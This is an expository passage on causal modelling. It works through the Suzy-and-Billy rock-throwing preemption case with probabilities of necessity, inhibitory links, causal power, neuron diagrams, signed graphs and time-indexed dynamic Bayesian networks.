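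A case from Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, shows how this can matter outside the laboratory. A bank checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender wouldn't have got her the loan, because the bank would then have checked her score. Changing only her score wouldn't have either, because the bank never looked at it. Urbaniak and colleagues object that probabilities of necessity and sufficiency assign comparable responsibility to her credit and her gender. To correct this, they hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check.

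### What the formula assumes

With C for the cause and E for the effect, the count of rounds amounts to this formula:

Probability of necessity = (P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / P(E | C)

For Suzy's throw, with Billy's held fixed, this is (0.99 − 0.9) / 0.99. Epidemiologists call the right-hand side the excess risk ratio. Tian and Pearl show that it equals the probability of necessity if there is no confounding (people with and without the cause don't differ in other ways that affect the outcome) and no prevention (the cause never stops the effect in anyone).

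Their invented lawsuit shows how confounding can make the formula wrong. A man died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it, so the formula gives (16 − 14) / 16 = 0.125. But outside the trial, among 1,000 people who chose the drug and 1,000 who didn't, 2 users and 28 non-users died. The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died. In fact 30 died. If the drug never prevents death, it must have killed two people, and these must be the two users who died. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, and the formula gives a lower figure because terminally ill patients avoided the drug.

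Without the assumption of no prevention, the formula gives only a lower limit. For Suzy's throw, the general bounds put the probability of necessity between 0.091 and 0.101. Prevention occurs when the bystander catches Billy's rock whenever both children throw. If Suzy's improved aim is independent of how Billy's rock would have flown, then in 9 of every 1,000 rounds she misses and the bottle survives, although Billy alone would have broken it. The probability of necessity for her throw is then 0.1, within the bounds, but every time the bottle broke, it was her rock that broke it. So the coarse table nearly determines how often her throw was necessary, but not how often her rock broke the bottle.

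These numbers matter in court, where a claimant must often show that the defendant's act was more likely than not a cause of the harm. Under both assumptions, the probability of necessity exceeds 0.5 only if the cause more than doubles the risk. Each child's throw multiplies the risk that the bottle breaks by only 1.1, so a court that required doubling would clear both children, even though it would be certain that at least one of them broke the bottle. Courts don't always require doubling. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a British case from 2011 described by Luo and colleagues, workplace asbestos exposure had multiplied the risk of mesothelioma by only about 1.18. The Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure, because it had "materially increased the risk".

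Probabilities of necessity can also add up to more than 1. For a smoker exposed to asbestos who develops lung cancer, they are about 0.85 for smoking and 0.79 for asbestos. Luo and colleagues therefore assign all the responsibility to one factor when only that factor made the difference, and half to each when both were needed or either would have been enough. Their formula, which also assumes no confounding and no prevention, gives 51.77% to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to other factors.

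For the bottle, the same formula gives each child 50%, whoever was first. In the 810 rounds in which either rock alone would have broken the bottle, the formula gives half the responsibility to the slower thrower, whose rock hit nothing. That may be a fair way to share blame when nobody knows the order, but it doesn't estimate which rock broke the bottle.

### An effect that the causes do not share

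Sometimes another effect shows which cause acted. In Schaffer's *Overlappings* (2000), Merlin casts a spell with a 0.5 chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana independently casts one with a 0.5 chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, but the queen doesn't. Morgana's spell must have failed, so Merlin's turned the prince into a frog.

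Schaffer was arguing against the view that anything that directly raises an effect's probability is a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) counts theories based on raising probabilities among the leading accounts of causation in the second half of the twentieth century. Morgana's spell raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog from 0.5 to 0.75, yet it didn't cause the change. Schaffer stipulates that the spells act without intermediate steps, so we can't explain this by a step that went wrong. In his physical example, a box contains one atom of uranium-238 and one of radium-226, either of which can decay and emit an alpha particle. Later the box contains an alpha particle, a thorium atom and the radium atom. Uranium turns into thorium when it decays, so the particle came from the uranium.

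A network with only the two spells and the prince is another noisy-OR, now with strength 0.5. Given that both spells were cast and the prince is a frog, the three possibilities (only Merlin's spell worked, only Morgana's did, or both did) each have probability 1/3. If we also observe the king and the queen, we can tell which spells worked, but we can't simply draw arrows from the spells to all three people. Even given that both spells were cast, the king's becoming a frog raises the prince's chance from 0.75 to 1, although neither change influences the other, and this violates the Markov condition. We can restore the condition by adding a node for each spell that records whether it works or, if we accept that nothing comes between a spell and its results, by using one variable that records who became a frog.

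The extra effect must depend on the cause's success, not just its presence. If Merlin's spell always produced a flash of light, the flash would show that he had cast it but not that it had worked. Such an effect may not exist. Schaffer contrasts his case with one in which both spells target only the prince. The philosopher Michael Tooley held that there could still be a fact about which spell was the cause, even if nothing else in the world differed. Schaffer thinks Tooley assumes what he needs to prove.

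Finding out which cause acted doesn't make that cause necessary. Once we know that the king is a frog and the queen isn't, the probability of necessity for Merlin's spell is 1, because Morgana's spell failed. Preemption is different, as Pearl's version of a story by the philosopher Patrick Suppes shows. One enemy poisons a desert traveller's water. Another, unaware of the poison, shoots the canteen and empties it, and the traveller dies. Cyanide in the body would show that the traveller drank before the shot and that the poison was the cause. Signs of dehydration would point to the shot. But even if the pathologist finds cyanide, the probability of necessity for the poisoning is 0, because without the poison the traveller would have died of thirst.

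## Inhibitory links: what an arrow leaves unsaid

In the refined network, the only difference between Suzy's throw and Billy's is an arrow from her hit (SH) to his (BH). This arrow is an inhibitory link, meaning that one event makes another less likely or stops it. The arrows in a causal Bayesian network all look alike, but the network can still represent inhibition, although people sometimes complain that it can't. "Inhibition" can mean several things, and an ordinary probability table can encode each of them.

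Aspirin lowers the probability of a headache, whatever its cause. Nasal spray blocks the influence of one cause, since it stops headaches from a cold but not from dehydration. Carroll and Cheng (2009), in *Preventative Scope in Causation*, call aspirin a broad preventer and nasal spray a narrow one. Suzy's hit stops a process already under way, since Billy's rock is in the air when hers breaks the bottle.

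### What the tables can hold

Carroll and Cheng showed forty students the results of imaginary clinical trials. In one of their two cover stories, a fruit causes headaches and a juice may prevent them. There were four trials of fifty people each, and the results came in two versions:

| Ate the fruit | Drank the juice | Headaches if the juice is a broad preventer | Headaches if it is a narrow preventer |
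|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 10 |
| yes | no | 40 | 40 |
| no | yes | 5 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 20 | 15 |

Dividing by fifty turns each column into an ordinary probability table for a headache node with two parents. The broad juice halves the number of headaches whether or not people ate the fruit, but the narrow juice does nothing for people who didn't eat the fruit. If we pool the fruit-eaters with everyone else, the two juices look identical, because each cuts headaches from 50 in 100 to 25 in 100.

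A table can also encode that a process was stopped, if the process has its own node. In the refined network, the probability of Billy's hit is 0.9 when he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit, and 0 otherwise. The coarse network has no node for Billy's hit. In that network, when Billy throws, Suzy's throw raises the bottle's chance of shattering from 0.9 to 0.99 and does not lower any entry.

But the graph is the same for both juices. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, point out that an arrow can stand for effects that go in different directions for different people. Suppose that, in every hundred patients, a drug cures ten who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevents the recovery of ten who would otherwise have recovered. The recovery rate is the same with and without the drug, but the graph should still have an arrow from the drug to recovery. Suzuki and colleagues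 add that such exact cancellation would be fairly rare in large samples.

### Putting a strength on prevention

Cheng had earlier developed a theory that gives each arrow a kind, generative or preventive, and a strength between 0 and 1, called its causal power. The power of a generative cause is the probability that it produces the effect when nothing else does. The power of a preventive cause is the probability that it stops an effect that would otherwise have occurred. If the cause acts independently of the unknown causes in the background, we can calculate its power from frequencies:

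Generative power = (P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (1 − P(E | not C))

Preventive power = (P(E | not C) − P(E | C)) / P(E | not C)

Without the juice, the fruit has a causal power of (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. The broad juice has a preventive power of 0.5, whether we calculate it from people who ate the fruit or from people who didn't. To predict the rate of headaches in people who had both, we combine the background and the fruit with a noisy-OR, which gives 0.8, and multiply by 0.5, the fraction of headaches the juice doesn't prevent. The result is 0.4, or 20 in 50.

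The narrow juice reduces only the fruit's share. With background strength a, fruit strength c and juice strength p, the probability of a headache is

P(headache | fruit, juice) = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − c × (1 − p))

To get 15 headaches in 50, p must be about 0.83. Carroll and Cheng report 0.625, which is the drop from 40 to 15 as a fraction of 40. But those 40 include headaches from other causes, which a narrow preventer can't stop. With the background of 0.2 shown in the trials, a p of 0.625 gives about 21 headaches.

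Preventive power is undefined if the effect never occurs without the preventer, because the denominator in its formula is zero. For example, if Billy never throws, we can't learn whether Suzy's hit would stop his rock, however many times she throws. *Why Causation Need not Follow From Statistical Association* describes this as a tacit principle of experimental design, and reports an experiment in which people without training reasoned in line with it.

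To use narrow prevention in a larger network, we must label each preventive arrow with the parents whose influence it blocks. We then reduce the strength of each of those parents before combining them all with a noisy-OR. A few strengths and labels are enough to fill in the whole table. This looks like a natural way to represent preemption without adding nodes. We draw arrows from both throws to the bottle and label Suzy's throw as also blocking the influence of Billy's.

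Suzy's rock hits nine times in ten, so suppose that her throw blocks Billy's influence with strength 0.9. When both throw, the formula then gives the bottle a 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.909 probability of breaking, but the true figure is 0.99. The formula treats the blocking as independent of whether Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but she stops Billy's rock only in the rounds in which hers has already broken it. The only blocking strength that gives 0.99 is zero. A modeller can still attach the inhibitory label as a comment, but then the information about who was first comes from the modeller and doesn't affect the probabilities.

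Carroll and Cheng suggest that narrow prevention can also be explained by adding the step on which the preventer acts. Nasal spray, for example, reduces the sinus inflammation through which a cold causes a headache. The students had read that the fruit releases a neurotransmitter that causes headaches. After seeing the narrow results, they were more likely to choose a graph in which the juice acts on the neurotransmitter instead of directly on the headache. Once the neurotransmitter has its own node, the juice blocks the fruit's influence just by lowering the probability of that node. The refined network handles Suzy's hit in the same way.

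Even when we know the sign and strength of each influence, we need a rule, called a gate, for combining them. Rehder and Davis (2021), in *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*, use a logistic gate, in which generative links have positive weights and inhibitory links have negative ones. The weights add up, and a logistic curve turns the total into a probability, so each cause multiplies the odds of the effect by a fixed factor. In the trials, the fruit raises the odds of a headache from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. The broad juice lowers them from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 4/9. For somebody who has both, the odds are 1/4 × 16 × 4/9 ≈ 1.78, a probability of 0.64.

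The logistic gate predicts 32 headaches in 50 where Cheng's predicts 20, although they agree on the other three trials. Under Cheng's gate, a broad preventer with power 1 always stops the effect, while under the logistic gate a strong enough cause can outweigh any preventer. Choosing between them requires data on the causes in combination or knowledge of the mechanism.

### Drawing inhibition with neurons

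Philosophers have mostly preferred to make inhibition visible in the diagram. Lewis introduced neuron diagrams in 1986, and *What's Wrong with Neuron Diagrams?* calls them a "kind of lingua franca" for discussing causation. An ordinary neuron fires if at least one neuron that stimulates it fires and no neuron that inhibits it does. With stimulating neurons S1 to Sm and inhibiting neurons I1 to In, the rule is

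E = max(S1, …, Sm) × (1 − max(I1, …, In))

Billy's hit follows this rule, with his throw as the stimulating neuron and Suzy's hit as the inhibiting one.

But the rule covers few of the ways causes combine. A single inhibiting neuron prevents another from firing, however many neurons stimulate it, and without inhibition one stimulating neuron has the same effect as ten. A single ordinary neuron therefore can't represent a forest fire that needs both arsonists' matches, or a committee that passes a motion only if at least three of its five members vote for it.

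Philosophers invent new kinds of neuron for such cases. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) presents a programming language for drawing and analysing neuron diagrams. It includes neurons with thick borders, which fire only if enough others stimulate them, and diamond-shaped neurons, which fire only if exactly one other does. Walkingshaw and Erwig report that critics find this practice too ad hoc and the diagrams too hard to reason about. They respond with a formal definition that lets a neuron compute any function of its inputs. That makes each neuron equivalent to a structural equation, but readers can then no longer tell from the lines what an influence does. For example, both lines into a diamond-shaped neuron are drawn as stimulating, but when one input is already firing, the other stops the neuron from firing.

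We can also build the diamond-shaped neuron from ordinary ones. Let neuron x fire if a fires and b doesn't, let y fire if b fires and a doesn't, and let both x and y stimulate e. Then e fires if exactly one of a and b does. The limit therefore applies to a single neuron, and adding x and y gets around it, although they may not correspond to anything in the story.

An inhibiting line also leaves out when the inhibition begins. Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, discusses two stories that other philosophers draw with the same neuron diagram. In a story by Hall, a malfunction destroys a fighter plane whose pilot would otherwise have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. In an example by Schaffer, pulling the trigger of a gun moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the gun fires. In each, one event prevents a second from preventing a third. But the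 catch had been holding the spring back all along, while the pilot had not yet begun to stop the bomber, and the diagram doesn't show this difference. Skow argues that interrupting an act of prevention is causation and that blocking one before it starts isn't, so pulling the trigger caused the shot but the malfunction didn't cause the bombing. Skow acknowledges that this makes switching off a dying patient's life support a cause of death, which is awkward for people who think that it only allows the patient to die.

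Inhibition can also have a duration. In the experiment reported in *What you didn't see* (2020), people watched devices switch on and off and tried to work out their causal structure. A preventative link blocked every activation of its effect for a short time. A description of such a link has to include when the preventer acted and how long the blocking lasted.

### Signs and paths

Plus and minus signs on ordinary arrows give more information than a bare graph but less than a full table. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, define the signs using structural equations. An arrow from A to Y is positive if raising A never lowers Y, whatever the values of Y's other parents and the background variables. It is negative if raising A never raises Y. Otherwise the arrow has no sign.

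Some arrows have no sign. A stairwell light with two switches may be wired to be on when exactly one switch is up. Moving a switch up turns the light on when the other is down and off when the other is up, so neither arrow has a sign. In a simple majority vote, every arrow is positive, because an extra vote in favour never hurts the motion, but a quorum rule can change this. Suppose a committee needs three members present and only two come, both in favour. The motion fails. If an opponent turns up to vote against it, the committee has a quorum and the motion passes by two votes to one. If a second opponent comes, the vote is tied and the motion fails. Turning up to vote against a motion can therefore pass it or defeat it, so the arrow from an opponent's attendance to the result has no sign either.

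VanderWeele and Robins also use a weaker definition, essentially the "qualitative influence" that Wellman introduced in 1990 for networks with signs in place of numbers. An arrow is positive in this sense if raising A never lowers the probability that Y exceeds any given level, whatever the values of Y's other parents. In the example where the bystander catches Billy's rock whenever both children throw, the bottle is still more likely to break if Suzy throws, so the arrow from her throw is positive in the weaker sense. It isn't positive in the stronger sense, because when she misses, her throw can save a bottle that Billy would have broken. We can check the weaker sign with data on all the variables, but not the stronger one, because in any one round we see what happens either with the throw or without it.

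The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, so preventing a preventer counts as a positive influence. If any arrow on the path has no sign, the path has no sign either. If every directed path from A to Y is positive and we have adjusted for any confounding between A and Y, the probability of Y can't fall as A rises. The rule also applies to common causes. The dare makes both children more likely to throw and neither throw influences the other, so we know without using the probability tables that the throws can't be negatively correlated.

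Signs can also reveal a missing variable. VanderWeele and Robins consider smoking, high cholesterol and cardiovascular disease, and suppose that the arrow from smoking to disease is positive. Smokers should then have at least as much disease as non-smokers with the same cholesterol and stress levels. If they have less, some unmeasured factor may be influencing both cholesterol and disease. This is another case of explaining away, because among people with high cholesterol, smokers are less likely to have the hidden factor. If that factor also causes disease, smoking can appear to protect them.

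The rule gives no overall sign when paths have opposite signs, as they do in the refined network. The path from Suzy's throw through her hit to the bottle is positive. The path from her throw through her hit and Billy's hit to the bottle is negative because it has one negative arrow. The rule therefore gives no sign for her throw's overall influence, even though her throw broke the bottle. Billy's throw has only one path to the bottle, and it is positive, so the rule gives his throw a positive sign even though it did nothing.

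The conflict is easy to resolve with numbers. If Billy throws, Suzy's throw raises the chance that her rock breaks the bottle by 0.9 and lowers the chance that his does by 0.81, so the bottle's overall chance of breaking rises by 0.09. With perfect aim, the increase and decrease are both 1 and cancel exactly, which is why her throw fails the but-for test.

We can't identify the cause from cancellation alone. Walkingshaw and Erwig use an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder threatens the hiker's life and also prompts the ducking, so it too has one path of each sign, and the two cancel. Yet the boulder hardly seems to be a cause of the hiker's survival, whereas Suzy's throw clearly caused the shattering. A program that traces dependence back link by link counts the boulder as a cause of the survival. Walkingshaw and Erwig prevent this by labelling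 ducking as an action, where the tracing stops, so the user has to supply information that the signs don't contain.

Biologists face conflicting paths in networks of genes and proteins. *Assessing statistical significance in causal graphs* describes a method that uses only the shortest path from one node to another. This gives the right sign for the rocks, because the shortest path from Suzy's throw to the bottle is positive. But suppose she throws a pebble that always hits first, breaks the bottle only one time in five, and otherwise knocks it out of the path of Billy's rock. If Billy throws, her throw lowers the bottle's chance of breaking from 0.9 to 0.2. The shortest path is still positive, so the method gives the wrong sign.

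### The arrow that turns round

All these methods assume that we know which event inhibits which. For aspirin and headaches this is no problem, since a headache doesn't stop aspirin from working. For the two rocks, it is what we want to find out. The inhibitory arrow runs from SH to BH because Suzy's rock arrives first. If Billy's arrived first, the arrow would run from BH to SH, and if they arrived together, there would be no arrow. Anyone who draws a fixed inhibitory arrow from Suzy's hit to Billy's, whether with a minus sign, a strength or a line ending in a dot, has assumed that her rock arrived first.

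Now suppose the order of the throws varies. Both children always throw, each has a 0.9 chance of hitting an intact bottle, and each throws first in half the rounds. Only Suzy hits in 49.5% of rounds, only Billy in 49.5%, and neither in 1%. A network with an arrow from SH to BH can match these figures exactly if the table for BH gives Billy a chance of about 0.98 of hitting when Suzy doesn't and no chance when she does, and a network with the arrow reversed can match them exactly too.

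Both networks give the wrong probability when somebody intervenes. If we catch Suzy's rock in mid-air, Billy hits with probability 0.9, whoever would have been first. The network with the arrow from SH to BH gives 0.98 instead, because when nobody intervenes, Suzy not hitting is evidence that Billy was first and had already broken the bottle. A catch is no evidence about the order. The network with the reversed arrow does worse. In it, the catch has no influence on Billy, so his chance of hitting stays at 0.495.

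One might try to keep both possibilities open by drawing both arrows. With perfect aim, the equations are then

- SH = min(ST, 1 − BH)
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

If only one child throws, these equations have a single solution. If both throw, they have two solutions, one in which only Suzy's rock hits and one in which only Billy's does. The equations therefore don't determine whose rock hits, which is what we wanted to know.

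If the links are probabilistic, the result is not even a probability distribution. Suppose that each rock has a 0.9 chance of hitting if the other hasn't hit, and no chance if it has. When both children throw, the product rule gives 0.9 for "only Suzy hits", 0.9 for "only Billy hits" and 0.01 for "neither hits", which add up to 1.81 instead of 1. The two arrows between the hits form a cycle, and Bayesian networks ban cycles to prevent such results.

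Adding a node to show who was first doesn't remove the cycle as long as the hits still influence each other directly. Only one of the two arrows would matter for each value of that node, but the graph has to contain both. Suzuki and colleagues advise using separate nodes for each time whenever a diagram has to show temporal order. This removes the cycle because an earlier hit by either child can then stop a later hit by the other, without any arrow running backwards in time.

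## Copying the network for each moment

The simplest way to give each moment its own nodes is to copy every variable once per moment. The single node for whether the bottle is broken becomes one node for whether it is broken at step 1, another for step 2, and so on.

### Hit now, broken from then on

Halpern and Pearl give a network of this kind, simplified from one by Pearl. T(i) is 1 if somebody throws a rock at step i, H(i) is 1 if a rock hits the bottle at step i, and BS(i) is 1 if the bottle is broken at step i. The bottle starts whole, so BS(0) is 0. For simplicity, a rock arrives in the same step in which somebody throws it. Two equations hold at every step:

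- H(i) = min(T(i), 1 − BS(i−1))
- BS(i) = max(BS(i−1), H(i))

A rock hits the bottle at a given step if somebody throws at that step and the bottle was whole one step earlier. The bottle is broken at a given step if it was broken one step earlier or a rock hits it at that step.

Suppose Suzy throws at step 1, Billy throws at step 2 and nobody throws at step 3. The bottle is whole when Suzy's rock arrives, so H(1) and BS(1) are both 1. When Billy's rock arrives, BS(1) is already 1, so H(2) is 0. BS(2) and BS(3) are 1 because a broken bottle stays broken. No node represents whose rock hit the bottle, so the equations avoid the objection that having a separate node for each child's hit assumes the answer.

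However, they take the numbering of the steps from the story. Step 1 is defined as the time when Suzy threw, and step 2 as the time when Billy threw. Their first two equations for the hits are therefore H(1) = ST and H(2) = min(BT, 1 − BS(1)), and no setting of ST and BT puts Billy's throw first. If Billy threw first, the modeller has to swap ST and BT in the equations. As with a fixed inhibitory arrow, the modeller must know the order before writing the model.

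We can avoid this by giving each child a node at every step. ST(i) is 1 if Suzy throws at step i, BT(i) is 1 if Billy does, and T(i) = max(ST(i), BT(i)). The same equations then cover every order:

| Order | ST(1) | BT(1) | ST(2) | BT(2) | H(1) | BS(1) | H(2) | BS(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
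| Together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottle has the same history in all three rows, and only the throws differ. The context fixes the throws, so it now includes their order, and the equations are the same in every row. In the coarse network, ST is 1 if Suzy throws at any step, so it is the maximum of ST(1) and ST(2). Suzy's and Billy's maximums are both 1 in every row, so the coarse network does not record the order of the throws.

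Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* that an intervention in such a network must include a time. Setting ST(1) to 0 cancels Suzy's throw, while setting ST(1) to 0 and ST(2) to 1 delays it. The coarse network has no intervention for a delay. A steel shutter that drops between the two arrivals is also easy to represent, by setting H(2) to 0.

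Dividing the effect into steps also changes the result of the but-for test. If Suzy is first, BS(1) depends on her throw, so by that test she caused the bottle to be broken at step 1. But BS(2) and BS(3) would have been 1 even without her throw. This resembles the view that events are fragile, except that "broken at step 1" and "broken at step 3" are separate nodes, and we must choose which one to ask about.

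We often care about the bottle's later state. Halpern and Pearl imagine that Joe can't drink his favourite chocolate cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night. If Suzy hadn't thrown, he would have gone without it at the same time and in the same way, yet her throw still seems to be a cause of his disappointment and Billy's doesn't. The added steps don't give Lewis's account a chain of dependence from Suzy's throw to the later state either. BS(2) doesn't depend on BS(1), because if the bottle had been whole after step 1, Billy's rock would have broken it at step 2. Halpern and Pearl's definition tests for dependence while holding chosen variables at particular values, and it counts Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause of BS(3).

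### Adding chances

The probabilistic version of this construction is a dynamic Bayesian network. It has one copy of each variable per time step, and each node's table refers to nodes in the same step or earlier ones. To track whose rock broke the bottle, we can replace H(i) with SH(i) for Suzy's hit and BH(i) for Billy's. Each is 1 with probability 0.9 if that child's rock arrives at step i and BS(i−1) is 0. Otherwise it is 0. The bottle is broken at step i if it was already broken or either rock hits it at that step.

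This network can handle the case in which both children always throw and each is first in half the rounds. We add a node for who is first, with arrows to the four throw nodes. If we catch Suzy's rock in mid-air, which sets SH(1) and SH(2) to 0, the bottle is still intact whether Billy's rock arrives at moment 1 or moment 2, and his rock hits it with probability 0.9. Neither network with one fixed arrow between the hits gave this correct answer. The network has no cycle, since SH(1) influences BH(2) through BS(1), and BH(1) influences SH(2) in the same way.

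The nodes for the bottle's state also let us use new kinds of evidence. Suppose we know that Suzy threw at step 1 and Billy at step 2, and we later find the bottle broken. The probability that Suzy's rock broke it is 0.909. A passer-by who saw the bottle between the two arrivals can tell us which rock broke it, even without having seen either rock. If the bottle was whole, BS(1) is 0, so Suzy missed and Billy's rock must have broken it. If it was already broken, Suzy's rock broke it.

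*"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* (2025) distinguishes stationary dynamic networks, in which the links and their strengths stay the same over time, from non-stationary ones. The network for the bottle is stationary if both children's aim stays constant, and non-stationary if Suzy's arm gets tired. A stationary network is far easier to learn from data, because every step in a recording provides another sample from the same probability tables. If the tables change at every step, a recording of a thousand steps provides only one sample from each.

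### The bottle that mends itself

It's easy to add time steps and get the wrong behaviour. Gladyshev and colleagues begin with the coarse equation and let each influence take one step:

BS(i) = max(ST(i−1), BT(i−1))

In their example, Suzy throws at step 2 and Billy at step 4. The equation for the bottle depends only on whether somebody threw one step earlier. The bottle is therefore broken at step 3, whole again at step 4 because nobody threw at step 3, and broken again at step 5.

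To fix this, we add BS(i−1) to the maximum, so that a broken bottle stays broken. If we draw one node per variable, as Gladyshev and colleagues do, the bottle's node gets an arrow to itself. If we draw one node per step, the arrow goes from BS(i−1) to BS(i), and there is no cycle.

In a network whose arrows reach back only one step, the current state must include everything about the past that still matters. Gladyshev and colleagues illustrate this with a medicine that cures a patient only if taken on two consecutive days. A recovery variable with only the values "ill" and "recovered" doesn't record whether the patient took the medicine the day before, so they add a middle value of one half, which means the patient has had one dose and will recover after taking another the next day. They also make recovery permanent, so missing a later dose doesn't undo it.

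One-step delays also help with the pair of equations in which each hit blocks the other. With delays, they become:

- SH(i) = min(ST(i−1), 1 − BH(i−1))
- BH(i) = min(BT(i−1), 1 − SH(i−1))

ST(i) and BT(i) now mean that Suzy and Billy, respectively, have thrown by step i, so each variable stays at 1 after the throw. Without delays, these equations had two solutions when both children threw. With delays, the order of the throws determines which solution holds. If Suzy has thrown by step 0 and Billy only by step 1, SH becomes 1 at step 1 and keeps BH at 0 from then on. If Billy throws first, BH becomes 1 and keeps SH at 0.

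Gladyshev and colleagues argue that cycles cause no technical difficulty when every arrow takes at least one step. The delayed equations do always have exactly one solution, but it may make no sense. If both children have thrown by step 0, both hits are 1 at step 1, 0 at step 2, 1 at step 3, and so on forever. Once a rock has hit the bottle, it should stay true that it has, but the model again lacks a memory. If we add SH(i−1) and BH(i−1) to the equations in the same way as for the bottle, both hits stay at 1 and we get an ordinary tie.

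### Causes that sustain and causes that act once

The bottle's state at each moment must depend on its earlier state, because undoing the throw does not repair the bottle. Ross and Woodward, in *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, call a causal relation reversible if undoing the change in the cause can undo the effect. If a light is on whenever switch A or switch B is on, the relation between the switches and the light is reversible. A rock breaking a bottle, a bullet killing someone and a flame burning a letter are examples of irreversible causation.

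Static variables suit the reversible kind. The equation "the light is on if A or B is on" holds at every moment, whatever happened earlier, so it stays true when we leave time out. The equation for the bottle, "the bottle is broken if Suzy throws", holds only at the moment her rock lands. A minute later she isn't throwing but the bottle is still broken, and if she throws again, there is no intact bottle to hit. Ross and Woodward observe that people who use such equations rely on restrictions the equations don't contain, such as that the bottle was whole beforehand and stays broken.

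Even with a reversible cause, static variables omit how the system reached its current state. In 2010 Clark Glymour and colleagues presented four transitions that end in the same state but invite different causal judgements, and they proposed treating causes as changes from an initial state. The light also has four transitions that end with both switches on:

| Switch A before | Switch B before | Light before | What turned the light on |
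|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | both switches, though either would have been enough |
| on | off | on | not switch B, since the light was already on |
| off | on | on | not switch A, since the light was already on |
| on | on | on | nothing that happened in this interval |

In a static model, both switches and the light are on in every row. Halpern (2014) discusses problem cases of this sort, from Glymour and colleagues, Hall and others, in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*. Halpern argues that in each case the simple model fits two stories about which we have different intuitions, and that adding well-chosen variables separates them. For the light, the added variables can be copies of the switches and the light from the previous step. This gives Glymour and colleagues the initial state they want without a new kind of model.

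With both steps in the network, we can ask separately what made the light go on and what causes it to be on afterwards. If switch A goes on first and switch B a little later, A alone made the light go on. But Ross and Woodward think it most natural to say that both switches cause the light to be on afterwards, since either would keep it on by itself. They don't regard this case as preemption, because B wasn't on when A turned on the light. In their irreversible version, the light stays on forever once somebody has turned on either switch, so A is the only cause even if B is turned on later.

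Ignoring irreversibility can also lead a researcher to miss a causal relation. Ross and Woodward imagine a region where wages fall, and marriage rates fall as a result. People's attitudes then change, so marriage rates stay low while wages recover and go up and down for years. A researcher who regresses the marriage rate on the current wage alone will find almost no correlation and may conclude that wages never mattered. A model with a node for last year's marriage rate, and a rule that keeps a low rate low, can capture the effect of the first fall in wages.

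Ross and Woodward think that irreversibility also gives a simpler solution for the two rocks. Once Suzy's rock has shattered the bottle, no later event can cause the shattering. Billy's rock arrives later, so it wasn't a cause, and we don't need an arrow from Suzy's hit to Billy's. This is correct for the bottle, but it takes Suzy's hit as given and only rules out later rivals. It doesn't help if two processes reach the effect at the same moment, or if the backup's process stops before the effect occurs.

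They also object to the arrow from SH to BH itself. They think distinct variables should be able to take any combination of values. If Suzy's rock arrives first, the two rocks can't both hit an intact bottle, so one hit excludes the other by the meaning of the words. Her rock doesn't deflect Billy's or interfere with it. They also find BH = 0 ambiguous, since it can mean that the bottle was already broken or that Billy missed an intact one. Halpern, who once defended such a restriction on variables in work with Hitchcock, has since told them that the restriction isn't defensible.

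The time-indexed equations partly answer this objection. They contain no arrow from one child's hit to the other's, and the bottle's state at step 1 shows which kind of 0 we have at step 2. But a node for hitting an intact bottle at step 2 can't be 1 when the bottle was already broken after step 1, unless somebody replaces the bottle. We could instead use nodes for each rock's position, and let the bottle break if a rock reaches it while it is whole. Every combination of rock positions and earlier bottle states is then possible, and together they determine the bottle's state at each step.

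### The price of the copies

The most obvious drawback is size. A model with a throw node for each of two children, a hit node and a bottle node needs four nodes per step, so a hundred steps require four hundred. Stationary equations make this tolerable because the modeller writes them only once.

The network grows further if rocks take time to fly. In Gladyshev and colleagues' model, Suzy's rock reaches the bottle n steps after she throws it and Billy's k steps after he does. If she throws at step t and he throws at step u, the bottle breaks at step min(t + n, u + k). Suppose n is 2, k is 4, Billy throws at step 0 and Suzy throws at step 1. Suzy's rock arrives at step 3, before Billy's would have at step 4, even though he threw first. The order of arrival therefore depends on both the throw times, which are in the context, and the flight times, which are in the equations.

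They represent a delay of n steps by a chain of n − 1 extra nodes, one for each position of the rock in flight. Their alternative replaces each chain with a single node, which makes the graph smaller. However, several rocks can be in the air at once, so the node needs a separate value for every possible pattern of rocks. A flight of twenty steps needs either nineteen extra nodes with two values each or one extra node with 524,288 values. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that models with delays of any length are equivalent to models with one-step delays. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) also uses only one-step delays, and extends the equations to cases where a state can have several possible successors.

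Gladyshev and colleagues give an algorithm that checks statements about a model's history, such as "if Billy had thrown at step 0, the bottle would have been broken from step 4 onwards". Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model. But they measure size with every equation written out as a table of values, and the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of variables.

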